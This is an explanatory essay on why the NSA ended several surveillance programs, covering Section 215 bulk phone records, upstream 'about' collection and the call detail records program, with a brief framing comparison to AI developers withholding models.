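# Why intelligence agencies gave up collection programs they were allowed to run, and what this suggests about AI developers

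## Which programs were given up, and by whose decision

In early 2019 the US National Security Agency (NSA) let the last court order behind its phone-records program expire. The statute that authorized the program was in force for about another year and did not require the agency to stop.

The NSA intercepts foreign communications for the American government, largely through standing collection programs, each of which gathers one kind of data under a stated legal authority. Some programs gather the content of messages, and others gather metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and for how long. Bulk collection means gathering large amounts of data without limiting it to particular people, numbers or accounts. Several of the programs that the NSA built after the attacks of 11 September 2001 have since ended. Congress banned one, and the agency closed others itself, under varying degrees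 of pressure. Companies that develop artificial intelligence make a similar choice when they hold back a model they could lawfully release, and the intelligence cases partly show why powerful organizations stopped.

### The law behind the programs

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created the FISA court, which approves and supervises surveillance under the act, mostly in secret and usually after hearing only the government's side. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the government must ordinarily show the court probable cause that a target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the line or place the government wants to watch. The large programs relied on broader powers than these.

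Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 amended FISA so that the government could demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The FISA court later accepted that this covered phone companies' records in bulk. Kris (2014), who had earlier run the Justice Department's National Security Division, dates the first such order to May 2006, with renewals every 90 days, in *On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things*. An order revealed in 2013 required a phone company to hand over daily the details of all calls with at least one end in the United States, including the numbers, time and length of each call, but not its content or the subscriber's name.

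In 2015 the USA Freedom Act banned bulk collection under Section 215 and created a narrower power over call records, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Under the new power the NSA could obtain a target's call records out to two hops, where the first hop is the people the target calls and the second is the people they call.

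Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures the agencies will follow, the FISA court approves the certification for up to a year, and the government can then direct American communications companies to help. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the agencies use Section 702 to target hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, and that the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

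Under Section 702, the NSA picks out messages using selectors, which are identifiers such as email addresses or phone numbers. It gets some messages from service providers and others through upstream collection, which intercepts traffic as it crosses the internet's backbone cables. Until 2017, upstream collection also took in messages that mentioned a target's selector but were neither to nor from the target, such as an email between two other people with the target's address in its text. Lawyers call this "about" collection.

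Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence collection outside FISA, mostly abroad, and does not require the FISA court's approval. Herchenroeder (2020) reported in *PCLOB Declines to Release Report on Surveillance-Related Order* that in March 2020 Richard Burr, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said a president could use the order to conduct surveillance without approval from Congress. Burr said this included the power over call records that lawmakers were then debating. If he was right, an agency could end a program under one authority and continue the collection under another.

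Once an agency holds the data, court-approved minimization procedures limit how it keeps, searches and shares information about Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) describes how the court reviews both the written procedures and how agencies have followed them and will follow them. A breach of a program's rules, intended or not, is a compliance incident. Because of the court's review, a run of incidents can put the yearly approval of a whole program at risk. PCLOB can investigate, report and recommend, but it has no power over approval.

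Congress has a cruder tool, the sunset, which is a date when a legal authority expires unless Congress renews it. The call-records power was due to expire in December 2019, but Congress moved the date to 15 March 2020, according to the trade publication FCW. Section 702 reached its sunset on 12 June 2026, but collection did not stop that day because orders already in force stay valid until they run out. The Congressional Research Service noted that, according to lawmakers and congressional aides, the FISA court had authorized another year of surveillance in March 2026.

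In mid-November Congress had still not revived the provision. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach its renewal to the annual defense bill. Collection stopped in 2019 while its statute was still in force, but in 2026 it continued after its statute had lapsed. An observer therefore cannot tell from the state of the law alone whether an agency is collecting.

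### Four questions to ask of each case

Restraint means not using a capability that one has, or could readily build, and is legally free to use. Many endings that officials have described as voluntary fit that definition only in part. Four questions help to sort them:

1. Was the program lawful at the time, and who disputed that?
2. Who made the decision to stop?
3. Did the agency lose the data, or did it get the same data another way?
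4. Did the halt last?

The legality of a program was seldom settled while it ran. The FISA court accepted bulk collection of phone records from 2006, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that the statute did not authorize it, and a federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in May 2015. If the NSA had stopped in 2010, it would have given up a program a court had approved, but by June 2015 an appeals court had just found that program unlawful.

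PCLOB found that the 2015 act did authorize the narrower program that followed. The dispute there was about how the NSA carried it out. Greg Nojeim, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FCW that the agency had taken in large numbers of bad records "in violation of the law". The FISA court repeatedly approved upstream collection. But in 2011, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has stressed, the court found that the NSA was violating the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, by keeping and searching certain purely domestic messages.

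The cases differ most in who made the decision. Congress banned the bulk phone-records program by statute, so its end was not an act of restraint by the NSA, whatever the agency thought of the program by then.

The NSA chose to end "about" collection while the FISA court was withholding approval for another year of surveillance under Section 702. The government had applied to renew its Section 702 certifications in September 2016. A month later, it told the court that analysts had been searching upstream data in ways the rules forbade. The court twice extended its review, then approved the renewal on 26 April 2017, after the government had submitted amendments that dropped "about" collection. The previous year's certifications stayed in force throughout, and no judge ordered the NSA to stop.

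Political leaders can also order a program stopped. In March 2004, after a dispute between the White House and the Justice Department, President George W. Bush apparently halted the bulk collection of internet metadata, which had run since October 2001 on presidential authority alone. Kris bases this account on a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which the government has never acknowledged.

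The 2019 halt comes closest to a free choice, since no court, president or legislature is known to have required it. But the NSA had announced in June 2018 that it was deleting call records, and Congress was due to decide on renewal. The Trump administration later asked for the power to be made permanent, FCW reported, which suggests that the executive branch wanted to keep the option after the NSA had stopped using it.

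How much an agency loses by ending a program depends on what replaces it. The 2004 halt lasted about four months, until the FISA court authorized the same kind of collection in July under a FISA provision written for devices that log the numbers a phone dials. According to the leaked draft that Kris quotes, the order "essentially gave NSA the same authority" as before, with a few added limits.

The 2015 ban also came with a substitute, a call-records power meant to preserve contact-chaining (tracing who calls whom outward from a target) on a smaller scale. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes this power as a concession that the bill's sponsors made to win the intelligence agencies' support. In 2026, six days before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley,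 likewise urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect on the same targets. They wrote that the agencies should, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

Whether a program has ended permanently is hardest to judge, because an agency can stop and keep everything it needs to start again. In the 2019 case, though, the NSA suspended the program and deleted the records it had acquired, according to a letter the director of national intelligence sent senators that August, which PCLOB quotes. *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, attached to the board's review, says the agency had also decommissioned the equipment it used to gather records from the phone companies. Restarting the program would have required new equipment as well as a new order.

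The end of "about" collection looked less final. The NSA (2017) announced it as "a responsible and careful approach at this time", though it also promised to delete the vast majority of the upstream internet messages it already held. The agency accepted losing some messages that were to or from a target, because its filters could not remove every "about" message without discarding some of those too.

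### The cases side by side

The table lists the best publicly documented cases of the NSA ending a program. Agencies in Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have also halted programs, under different laws.

| Program | Ran | Stated reason for the end | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk internet metadata, on presidential authority | October 2001 to March 2004 | None given publicly; the Justice Department disputed its legality | The president |
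| Bulk internet metadata, under FISA court orders | July 2004 to 2011 | "Operational and resource reasons" | The executive branch; no official named |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001 to 2015, under Section 215 from May 2006 | Statutory ban on bulk collection | Congress |
| "About" collection under Section 702 | 2008 to April 2017 | Mission needs, technical limits, Americans' privacy, "certain difficulties in implementation" | The NSA, while the FISA court withheld approval |
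| Call detail records, out to two hops | 2015 to early 2019 | Low intelligence value for the cost, and unreliable data | The NSA |

Only the last row shows an agency giving up a whole program that Congress had clearly authorized, with no court withholding approval. The program that ended in 2011 may be another example. The only public explanation for that ending is one sentence from a spokesperson for the director of national intelligence, which Kris quotes. The spokesperson also said the program "has not been restarted", but did not say whether the agency had found the data elsewhere.

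The table also leaves out one kind of decision-maker, the companies that hold the data. According to the same leaked draft, the phone-records program moved from presidential authority to FISA court orders in 2006 because of a provider's resistance rather than a dispute within the government. The program continued under the court orders.

### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can study only programs that someone has declassified or leaked. They would not know about a program that an agency quietly closed because it was dull or expensive, unless someone exposed it. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of endings that involved scandal, courts or Congress. They can show that a particular cause played a part in ending some programs, but not how often it does.

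The public knows even less about collection under Executive Order 12333, because there are no FISA court opinions on it to release. PCLOB wrote a detailed report on the order but, at the direction of intelligence officials, refused to release it when the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, filed a freedom-of-information request, Herchenroeder reported. The board's future is uncertain. President Trump fired two of its members without cause, and their case had reached an appeals court by November 2026, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

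Official documents arrive late and with gaps. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the 2017 court opinion with redactions (*Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*). In April 2026 the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the court's March authorization to be published within 15 days. In late June the Congressional Research Service found no sign that it had been published. Leaked papers supply some of what is missing, but Kris declines to vouch for any that the government has not acknowledged, and an inspector general's draft, even if genuine, is not a final finding.

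Agencies also have an interest in how the end of a program looks. The 2017 case offers a rare chance to check an agency's account, because both the NSA and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described what happened. The NSA presented its decision as the result of a broad review, put "mission needs" first among its reasons, and called the breaches "inadvertent". The court wrote of "significant non-compliance" whose full scope the government had not previously disclosed, and said that in January 2017 it was still not satisfied that the government understood the extent of the problem. Both accounts can be accurate, since analysts can break a rule often without meaning to. But someone who read only the press release would have thought the halt was much more voluntary than it was. For the program that ended in 2011, nearly all the available evidence comes from the agency, so its stated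 reason deserves less weight.

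## The bulk telephone records program and the Snowden leak

Much of the evidence about the bulk phone-records program comes from sources other than the NSA's public statements: declassified court orders, PCLOB's review of the classified files, and former officials who described the agency's internal arguments to a reporter. The former officials said some NSA managers wanted to end the program while it was still secret. The agency's leaders defended it once it became public.

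### How the program worked

President Bush authorized the program in October 2001, along with the bulk collection of internet metadata and the interception of some international calls and emails. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the telephone program ran until 2006 on authorizations that Bush renewed every month or two.

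An earlier leak led the government to bring the program to the FISA court. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the NSA was intercepting calls and emails, but not that it was collecting phone records. The phone companies became nervous about what they were handing over, and reporters at USA Today were already looking into it. In May 2006 the government therefore applied for a court order compelling the companies to help. It applied under Section 215, which Congress had renewed two months earlier after a long debate in which no one publicly mentioned the plan. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the application in a ten-page order, without a written opinion, and the NSA kept receiving the same records without interruption.

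Nearly all the calls had nothing to do with terrorism, but the government argued that the whole archive was relevant to terrorism investigations, as Section 215 required, because the NSA needed the records in bulk for its method of analysis. Until August 2013, when the public already knew about the phone program, no FISA court judge had explained in writing why the law allowed it.

Each 90-day order directed certain phone companies to send the NSA nearly all their new call records every day. Most of the records covered calls within the United States, including local calls. The NSA could keep them for five years.

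The rules barred analysts from browsing the archive. Each search had to start from a "seed", usually a phone number. By 2013, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the seed was associated with terrorism before an analyst could search. The search could then run out to three hops, one more than the later program allowed. PCLOB calculated that if each number has 75 new contacts, the second hop takes in 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

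The NSA searched on about 300 seeds in 2012. By the same arithmetic, those searches would cover more than 120 million phone numbers if none of the results overlapped. Late that year the FISA court let the NSA run the searches automatically and put the results in a separate database. Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without having to show grounds for suspicion about the number they typed in.

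The collection produced fairly few leads. In the program's first three years under court supervision, the NSA sent the FBI and other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 phone numbers.

### The compliance crisis of 2009

In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA had been breaking the central rule since the first court order. The agency kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared the list daily with the incoming records. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) recounted in a March order that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had passed the suspicion test. Since 2006 the NSA had repeatedly told the court in its reports that it vetted the numbers before listing them.

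The NSA said that some staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not records on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, conceded that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

Analysts had also broken the rule in manual searches. In October 2008 the government told the court that 31 analysts had searched the phone records over five days that April without realizing they were doing so. They used 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the suspicion standard. The NSA retrained its analysts and changed the software, but between December and late January two analysts searched the records using another 280 unchecked numbers. In February 2009, while Walton was considering what to do about the alert list, the agency found a second automated tool that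 had been searching the records with unapproved numbers since May 2006.

Walton concluded that the privacy rules had "never functioned effectively". The government had cited 275 reports to the FBI and three new preliminary investigations as results of the program, but Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation did not seem particularly significant. He told officials to explain how the program's value justified keeping so many Americans' records.

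Even so, Walton let the collection continue. The U.S. government (2009) had admitted that its descriptions to the court were inaccurate, but asked him not to rescind or modify the order. Officials had repeatedly told the court that the records were vital to national security, and Walton decided that it "would not be prudent" to cut them off. But he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each search, except where someone's life was in immediate danger. In September, after the NSA had reviewed its whole system and the FBI director had sworn to the program's value, Walton let the agency approve its own searches again under more detailed rules.

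PCLOB later found no significant intentional misuse in these breaches, which it attributed to the program's size and technical complexity. Over the next four years, the government reported ten more kinds of violation. Most were minor, but in one case a phone company sent the NSA a large number of customers' credit card numbers because of a software change.

The NSA lost unrestricted access to its own database for about six months because of the crisis. Walton acknowledged that the court had to rely heavily on the government's judgment of what national security required. Even serious breaches were not enough to end the program as long as the agency's leaders kept swearing that it was vital.

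### Two attempts to end it from inside

Some senior NSA officials were less sure of the program's value. *NSA dissenters warned of possible privacy backlash in 2009* (Dilanian, 2014) reported that a longtime code-breaker who had risen into top management learned about the program only in 2009. He told Alexander that storing the calling records of nearly every American changed the character of an agency meant to eavesdrop on foreigners, and warned of a scandal if the public found out. Other officials doubted that the program produced enough intelligence, partly because it missed most cellphone calls, which made up a growing share of all calls.

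The dissenters proposed leaving the records with the phone companies, in a standard format, and querying them when the NSA needed something. Alexander had technical staff study the idea, and the agency consulted the Justice Department, the White House and Congress. The Associated Press's *NSA officials objected to collecting US records*, an earlier version of the same story, reports that the new Obama administration considered the plan and then abandoned it.

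The reasons had a lot to do with secrecy. The Justice Department said the plan would require a change in the law, according to The Week's *NSA officials tried to stop phone record collection in 2009*, a summary of the AP's reporting. Key members of Congress had no interest in amending the law. The public and many lawmakers did not know the government was using it this way, and an open debate would have risked exposing the program.

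By early 2013, a proposal to end the collection was circulating among the NSA's top managers, as Dilanian (2015) reported for the AP. Its supporters argued that the program was expensive and its costs were rising, that it still missed most cellphone calls, and that it had not been central to unraveling terrorist plots. Like the dissenters of 2009, they also worried about public outrage if the program came to light.

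This plan went further than the earlier one. Some officials were now ready to give up the searchable archive entirely, since the FBI could still get a suspect's phone records with a court order. They would not have needed Congress to act, because the NSA could have let a 90-day order run out, as it had done with its bulk email metadata program in 2011.

But the proposal had not reached Alexander, and two former senior officials told Dilanian they doubted he would have approved it. Former officials also said Alexander believed the phone records, unlike the email records, still had crucial value.

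Marcy Wheeler, who writes about surveillance on the blog emptywheel, distrusted both AP stories. In *The 2009 Challenge to the Dragnet* (2014), she asked how anyone could write about the phone program in 2009 without mentioning that year's crisis before the FISA court. She thought the real news was that such a senior official had not learned of the program until eight years after it began.

In emptywheel's *The AP's Recycled "We Don't Need a Phone Dragnet" Story*, she mainly questioned the motives behind the second story. Both articles appeared while Congress was deciding what to do about the program, and she suspected officials were preparing to trade it for something they liked better. By her account, Alexander had testified a year earlier that he could do without the phone program if he had a classified data-sharing program. Congress was then considering a cybersecurity bill that might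 have provided one. She also argued that the AP was wrong to treat the NSA's email collection as a precedent for stopping outright, because the agency had moved it to other legal authorities in 2011.

Wheeler's evidence that the archive included cellphone calls was weaker. She first cited the Boston Marathon bombing case, because the FBI said it had used the program there, but she wrote in an update that the FBI had probably used a separate AT&T database. PCLOB's report shows that the NSA asked phone companies to remove cell-tower locations from their records before sending them, which implies that it was getting records of some cellphone calls, though it could still have been missing most of them.

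Her point about timing is fair. Officials who wanted Congress to accept a replacement had good reason to tell a reporter that the old program was worth little. This weakens the account of the 2013 proposal, which rests on officials who would not give their names, more than the account of the 2009 dissent. Alexander did not dispute the 2009 account, and told the AP on the record that the dissenter "had some great points".

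### The leak and the 54 cases

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published an article about the phone-records program, the first in a series based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Dilanian reported that the agency's leaders strongly defended the program to Congress and the public and did not disclose that some of their managers had been trying to end it.

Officials at first said that tracing suspects' calls had helped prevent scores of attacks. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that officials steadily scaled back this claim as members of Congress and others pressed them for details, until they were citing only one American case in which the phone archive had played a crucial part.

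The intelligence agencies had listed 54 counterterrorism cases in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". The list covered two programs, the phone records and the collection of foreigners' messages under Section 702, and only 12 of the cases involved phone records. People often mistook it for a list of 54 plots that the phone records had stopped. PCLOB used classified material to review the 12 phone records cases and sorted them by what the records had contributed. Some cases fall into more than one group.

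| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Helped identify an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Showed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
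| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

Officials often cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him to New York, where he realized they were watching him and gave up the plan. The phone archive's only concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number for an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

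The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver. A court convicted him and three others of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, about $8,500 according to the Los Angeles Times. In 2007 the NSA had found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia it was already tracking. The FBI had investigated Moalin once before, and his number had turned up in other open investigations, so PCLOB thought agents might well have found him anyway.

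The program's defenders also had arguments that did not depend on the list. PCLOB accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that one tool rarely stops an attack by itself. It also agreed that ruling out an American connection can save investigators time in urgent cases. Some officials compared the archive to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns down.

Officials also cited the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was phoning from San Diego. Officials argued that a national archive of call records would have revealed his location. PCLOB replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies for just that number's call records. It thought the agencies had mainly failed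 to share information, because the CIA had learned that al-Mihdhar could travel to the United States and did not tell the FBI.

PCLOB answered the insurance argument by pointing out that the archive had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the failed car bomb in Times Square. These cases don't prove that the archive would never have helped, but PCLOB saw little sign that bulk collection had produced anything the government could not have got by asking for particular suspects' records. The drawback was a database of nearly everyone's call records.

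David Medine, the board's chairman, told Dilanian that the NSA's internal critics had raised the same concerns as the board. He said the NSA officials who appeared before the board had nonetheless "put on a pretty strong defense for the program", but "their success stories didn't pan out". By all accounts Alexander believed in the program, but Congress and the public heard only his side of an argument that was still going on inside the agency.

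### From the leak to the shutdown

A week after the Guardian's first article, 13 senators asked PCLOB to investigate. President Obama set up a separate review group, whose members included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser. In December 2013, the group recommended that the NSA stop collecting the records. It said the program did little if anything to stop terrorism and warned that future officials might be tempted to misuse such a sensitive database.

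In January 2014 PCLOB also recommended ending the program, which it said had shown "minimal value". Most of its legal argument turned on the wording of Section 215:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Treating the whole nation's calls as "relevant" left the word with no limit.
- The statute did not provide for orders that made companies hand over new records every day as they created them.
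- Only the FBI could obtain records under the provision, and here they went to the NSA.

The board also found that the program violated a separate law restricting when phone companies may share customers' records with the government. Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to end the program.

Obama had seen the board's draft conclusions before he announced his decision on 17 January. He limited searches to two hops and, except in emergencies, required the FISA court to approve each seed. He also proposed that the phone companies keep the records and the government request them when needed, which was close to what the NSA's dissenters had suggested in 2009. But he insisted that this needed legislation, and in November 2014 a bill to do it fell two votes short of advancing in the Senate. Meanwhile, the government kept asking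 the FISA court to renew the program.

The ACLU had sued over the program, and on 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015) that Congress had never authorized it. The Intercept (2015) reported that the judges were unanimous and called the government's reading of "relevant" "unprecedented and unwarranted". The government had not said which investigation all these records were relevant to. According to excerpts published by the law firm Steptoe, the court thought the government was in effect treating all of counterterrorism as one enormous investigation.

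The judges did not decide whether the program was constitutional or order the NSA to stop. Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, and they preferred to let Congress act first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* (2015), Congress was debating whether to let the provision lapse, renew it as it was, or limit it. Renewing it unchanged would have meant endorsing a program that an appeals court had just found unlawful.

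On 2 June, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection and gave the NSA 180 days to switch to the narrower call-records power. On 29 June the FISA court ruled that the NSA could continue bulk collection during those months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. The NSA therefore ran the program for most of its last six months with the FISA court's approval, after another court had found that the original statute did not allow it.

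Bulk collection under Section 215 ended on 28 November 2015. After that date, analysts could no longer use the old records for intelligence, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Minimization Procedures Applicable to the Retention of Bulk Metadata*. Technical staff could consult them for three more months to check that the new system worked. The government then had to keep the records as evidence in lawsuits over the program, and destroy them once the courts no longer required this.

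### Would the NSA have stopped anyway?

The case for giving Snowden the credit is strong. Before the leak, the program had survived a crisis in the FISA court and a revolt by senior staff, and Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times. The review group, the PCLOB inquiry, the appeals court ruling and the act of Congress all followed within two years of the leak. The leak also removed the obstacle that had stopped the 2009 plan, because Congress could now amend the law without revealing a secret.

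The 2013 proposal and the end of the email program two years earlier support the other view, that the NSA would have dropped the program by itself. So does the agency's decision in 2019 to give up the narrower successor program because it yielded too little for its cost. These facts make an eventual end plausible, particularly as people made more of their calls on cellphones.

The NSA probably would not have ended the program voluntarily in 2013. Its director, Alexander, believed in the program and had kept it going in 2009, when his staff offered him a milder alternative. He stayed in his job until March 2014. The FBI also had a stake in the records, and its director had vouched for them in court. A voluntary end would probably have had to wait for another NSA director, and nobody can say how long that would have taken.

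The leak may have prolonged the program. The NSA could have let it lapse quietly in 2013, but after June of that year, stopping would have looked like an admission that the critics were right. Collection continued for almost two and a half years after the Guardian's article. However, Alexander might have rejected the proposal even without the leak.

It is clearer that the administration did not want to end the program without a replacement. From January 2014, Obama could have ended it by not applying for the next 90-day order, and PCLOB had told him that the government could still get suspects' records under other laws. He kept it running until Congress had provided a substitute. Judge Gerard Lynch, who wrote the May ruling, gave Congress the credit in a second opinion in *ACLU v. Clapper* in October 2015, writing that the act had "effectively put an end" to the program (Lynch, 2015).

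Snowden exposed the phone program and the Section 702 program in the same week, but Congress went on renewing Section 702 for years, so publicity alone does not explain why the phone program ended. The phone program was easier to give up because people with security clearances checked its success stories and found little substance in them.

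## Little intelligence for the money: the call detail records program

The program that replaced the bulk archive began on 29 November 2015. The phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two hops of a court-approved number. By early 2019 the agency had stopped requesting records. It had spent more than $100 million on the program and issued 15 intelligence reports from it.

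Most of the public evidence comes from a review that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published in 2020, with many details blacked out. The NSA and the FBI briefed the board several times, and its staff read 14 of the 15 reports.

### How one number became millions of records

The call detail records, like those in the bulk archive, showed who had called whom, when and for how long. They could also include identifiers for the handset and the SIM card.

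To get such records, the FBI applied to the FISA court through the Justice Department. The judge had to agree that a particular phone number or similar identifier met the same suspicion standard as a seed in the bulk program. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve the request first, and the government had seven days to apply to the court. An order lasted up to 180 days, and the court could renew it.

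The NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) sets out how the agency then collected the records:

1. It searched the metadata it already held for numbers in contact with the suspect's number. This included records it had gathered under other authorities, such as Executive Order 12333, but not the old bulk archive.
2. It sent the suspect's number and these first-hop numbers to the phone companies.
3. The companies sent back their records of calls involving any of those numbers. Records of the suspect's own calls could reveal new first-hop numbers, and records of the first-hop numbers' calls revealed the second hop.
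4. The NSA's system added the new first-hop numbers to its list and asked for their records too, before any person had looked at the results.
5. It repeated the request at intervals until the order ran out. It never sent the companies a second-hop number, so it did not collect a third hop.

In 2018 the government obtained 14 orders, and the NSA received 434,238,543 records, or about 31 million per order. FCW reported that those records came from targeting just 11 people, which works out to almost 40 million per person.

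The records contained more than 19 million different phone numbers, about 1.4 million per order. If a target had been in contact with *n* numbers, and each of those with *n* more, the two hops would cover *n* + *n*² numbers, so *n* would have to be nearly 1,200 for the total to reach 1.4 million. PCLOB had used 75 contacts per number to illustrate the bulk program. At that rate, each order would have covered 5,700 numbers, and all 14 orders about 80,000.

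Few people are in touch with 1,200 phone numbers in six months, but a few very busy lines can raise the average. If a suspect calls an airline's helpline, the helpline is a first-hop number and everyone else who calls it is two hops away. Calls from businesses can have the same effect. Klein (2019), in *Testimony of Board Chairman Adam I Klein*, told senators that the government's totals included "numbers used by business entities for marketing purposes".

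Duplicates also inflated the count of records, about 22 for every distinct phone number. The NSA counted both records when two companies reported the same call, and counted a record again when one company sent it twice. It acknowledged from the start that its figures would probably be too high.

The number of records per order rose about eightfold in two years, even though the number of orders fell:

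| Year | Court orders | Records received | Records per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 151 million | 3.8 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 434 million | 31 million |

The program's design may explain part of the rise, because later requests included each new first-hop number. With so few targets, one or two busy business lines could also greatly change a year's total.

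These figures alarmed people who thought Congress had ended mass collection. Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, and Asaf Lubin, then a research fellow there, argued in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (2020) that the technical workings of the phone system and the program could explain the figures. They thought the debate should move from how much the NSA collected to whether the program was useful.

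### Why the NSA could not trust the records

The automatic second request also multiplied mistakes. Suppose a phone company's record of a suspect's call shows the wrong number for the other party. The NSA's system treats that number as a first-hop contact and requests its call records from the companies. They send back accurate records for someone who has never been in touch with the suspect. The NSA has no right to those records under the act, but they contain no errors that would reveal the mistake.

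Based on 2018 averages, one wrong first-hop number would have brought in about 1,200 other numbers and 26,000 records. The system would also have sent new requests for the wrong number's call records at each interval until the order expired.

The government sent the FISA court about a dozen notices of problems with the program. The most serious problem began when a phone company supplied inaccurate first-hop numbers. In 2018 the government told the court about these errors and said that four applications for orders to collect more records had relied on the inaccurate information. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the NSA deleted what it had obtained through the four applications and recalled one intelligence report.

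The agency then looked for similar anomalies in the other companies' records and found some. When asked, one company confirmed that it had also produced inaccurate data. The same company had reported a separate batch of records in which unrelated data had overwritten some fields.

By May 2018 the NSA had realized that neither it nor the companies could identify all the affected records, so it began deleting everything it had collected under the act since 2015. It notified the FISA court on 4 June and the public on 28 June. It rechecked the intelligence reports it had issued and said that none of them relied on the companies' errors.

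When the NSA deleted the records, it missed a small amount of data derived from them because it had misunderstood how one of its databases was set up. Its inspector general found this data in September, and the NSA had deleted it by 15 October.

The NSA kept collecting records after the deletion. Later in 2018, it noticed more data values than it expected in certain fields of one company's records. The company discovered that it had again sent incorrect data, and this time the company and the NSA could not solve the problem together. According to PCLOB, discussions with this company and the others, about three years into the program, helped the NSA better understand how they all kept their records.

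The public version of the board's report conceals exactly what was wrong with the data. Landau and Lubin looked for the cause in how phone networks identify phones. They called their explanation the first to fit the known facts, though they admitted that their discussion was "necessarily speculative".

A landline number belongs to a pair of wires that ends in a particular place, so a phone plugged in elsewhere has a different number. A mobile phone has no fixed place, so the network has to keep track of where it is. It does this using several identifiers, including the number that other people dial, one that belongs to the SIM card, and one that belongs to the handset. If the owner changes the SIM card, the SIM identifier changes but the handset identifier does not.

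Customers can also keep their number when they switch phone companies. Landau and Lubin note that some of the messages networks exchange to connect calls then identify the company and the physical line instead of giving the phone number. A system that follows contacts from record to record needs the right kind of identifier in every field. If another value appears where the other party's phone number should be, the software will treat it as a contact.

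This kind of explanation fits what PCLOB disclosed about overwritten fields and the NSA's late discovery of how the companies kept their records. It also makes deliberate overcollection less likely. But Landau and Lubin could not test it against the actual records, and the companies' errors may have had more than one cause.

Congress had moved the records out of the NSA's hands to protect privacy. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, told Landau that the act "transferred the compliance burden from NSA" to the phone companies, which had to send only the contacts that matched an approved request. The change also gave the agency access to records from more companies. But the NSA now depended on records that the companies created for their own business, and it still had to answer to the FISA court when those records were wrong.

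Whether the errors broke the law is partly a matter of interpretation. Klein testified that the board had found no abuse and no case of officials deliberately seeking forbidden records. The NSA had not received names, addresses, financial information or locations. Klein said that when records raised doubts about what the act allowed, the agency had read its powers narrowly, though a broader reading would have given it more leeway. The government told the FISA court that it considered the last group of questionable records valid under the statute, but the court never explicitly ruled on the point.

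The NSA let its last court order expire in early 2019 and told PCLOB in April that it had done so. Collection may have stopped sooner. Landau and Lubin cite a March 2019 Washington Post article reporting that the NSA had collected no records since at least September 2018. Both dates could be right, because an order allows the agency to request records but doesn't require it to.

The NSA later told the board that it would start dismantling the system and spend any remaining money on other intelligence programs. By 5 August 2019 it had also told the board that it had deleted the records it still held. The agency had also deleted its records in 2018, but then it began collecting again. The 2019 deletion mattered more for the program's future because the agency also removed its means of collecting more.

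### What the money bought

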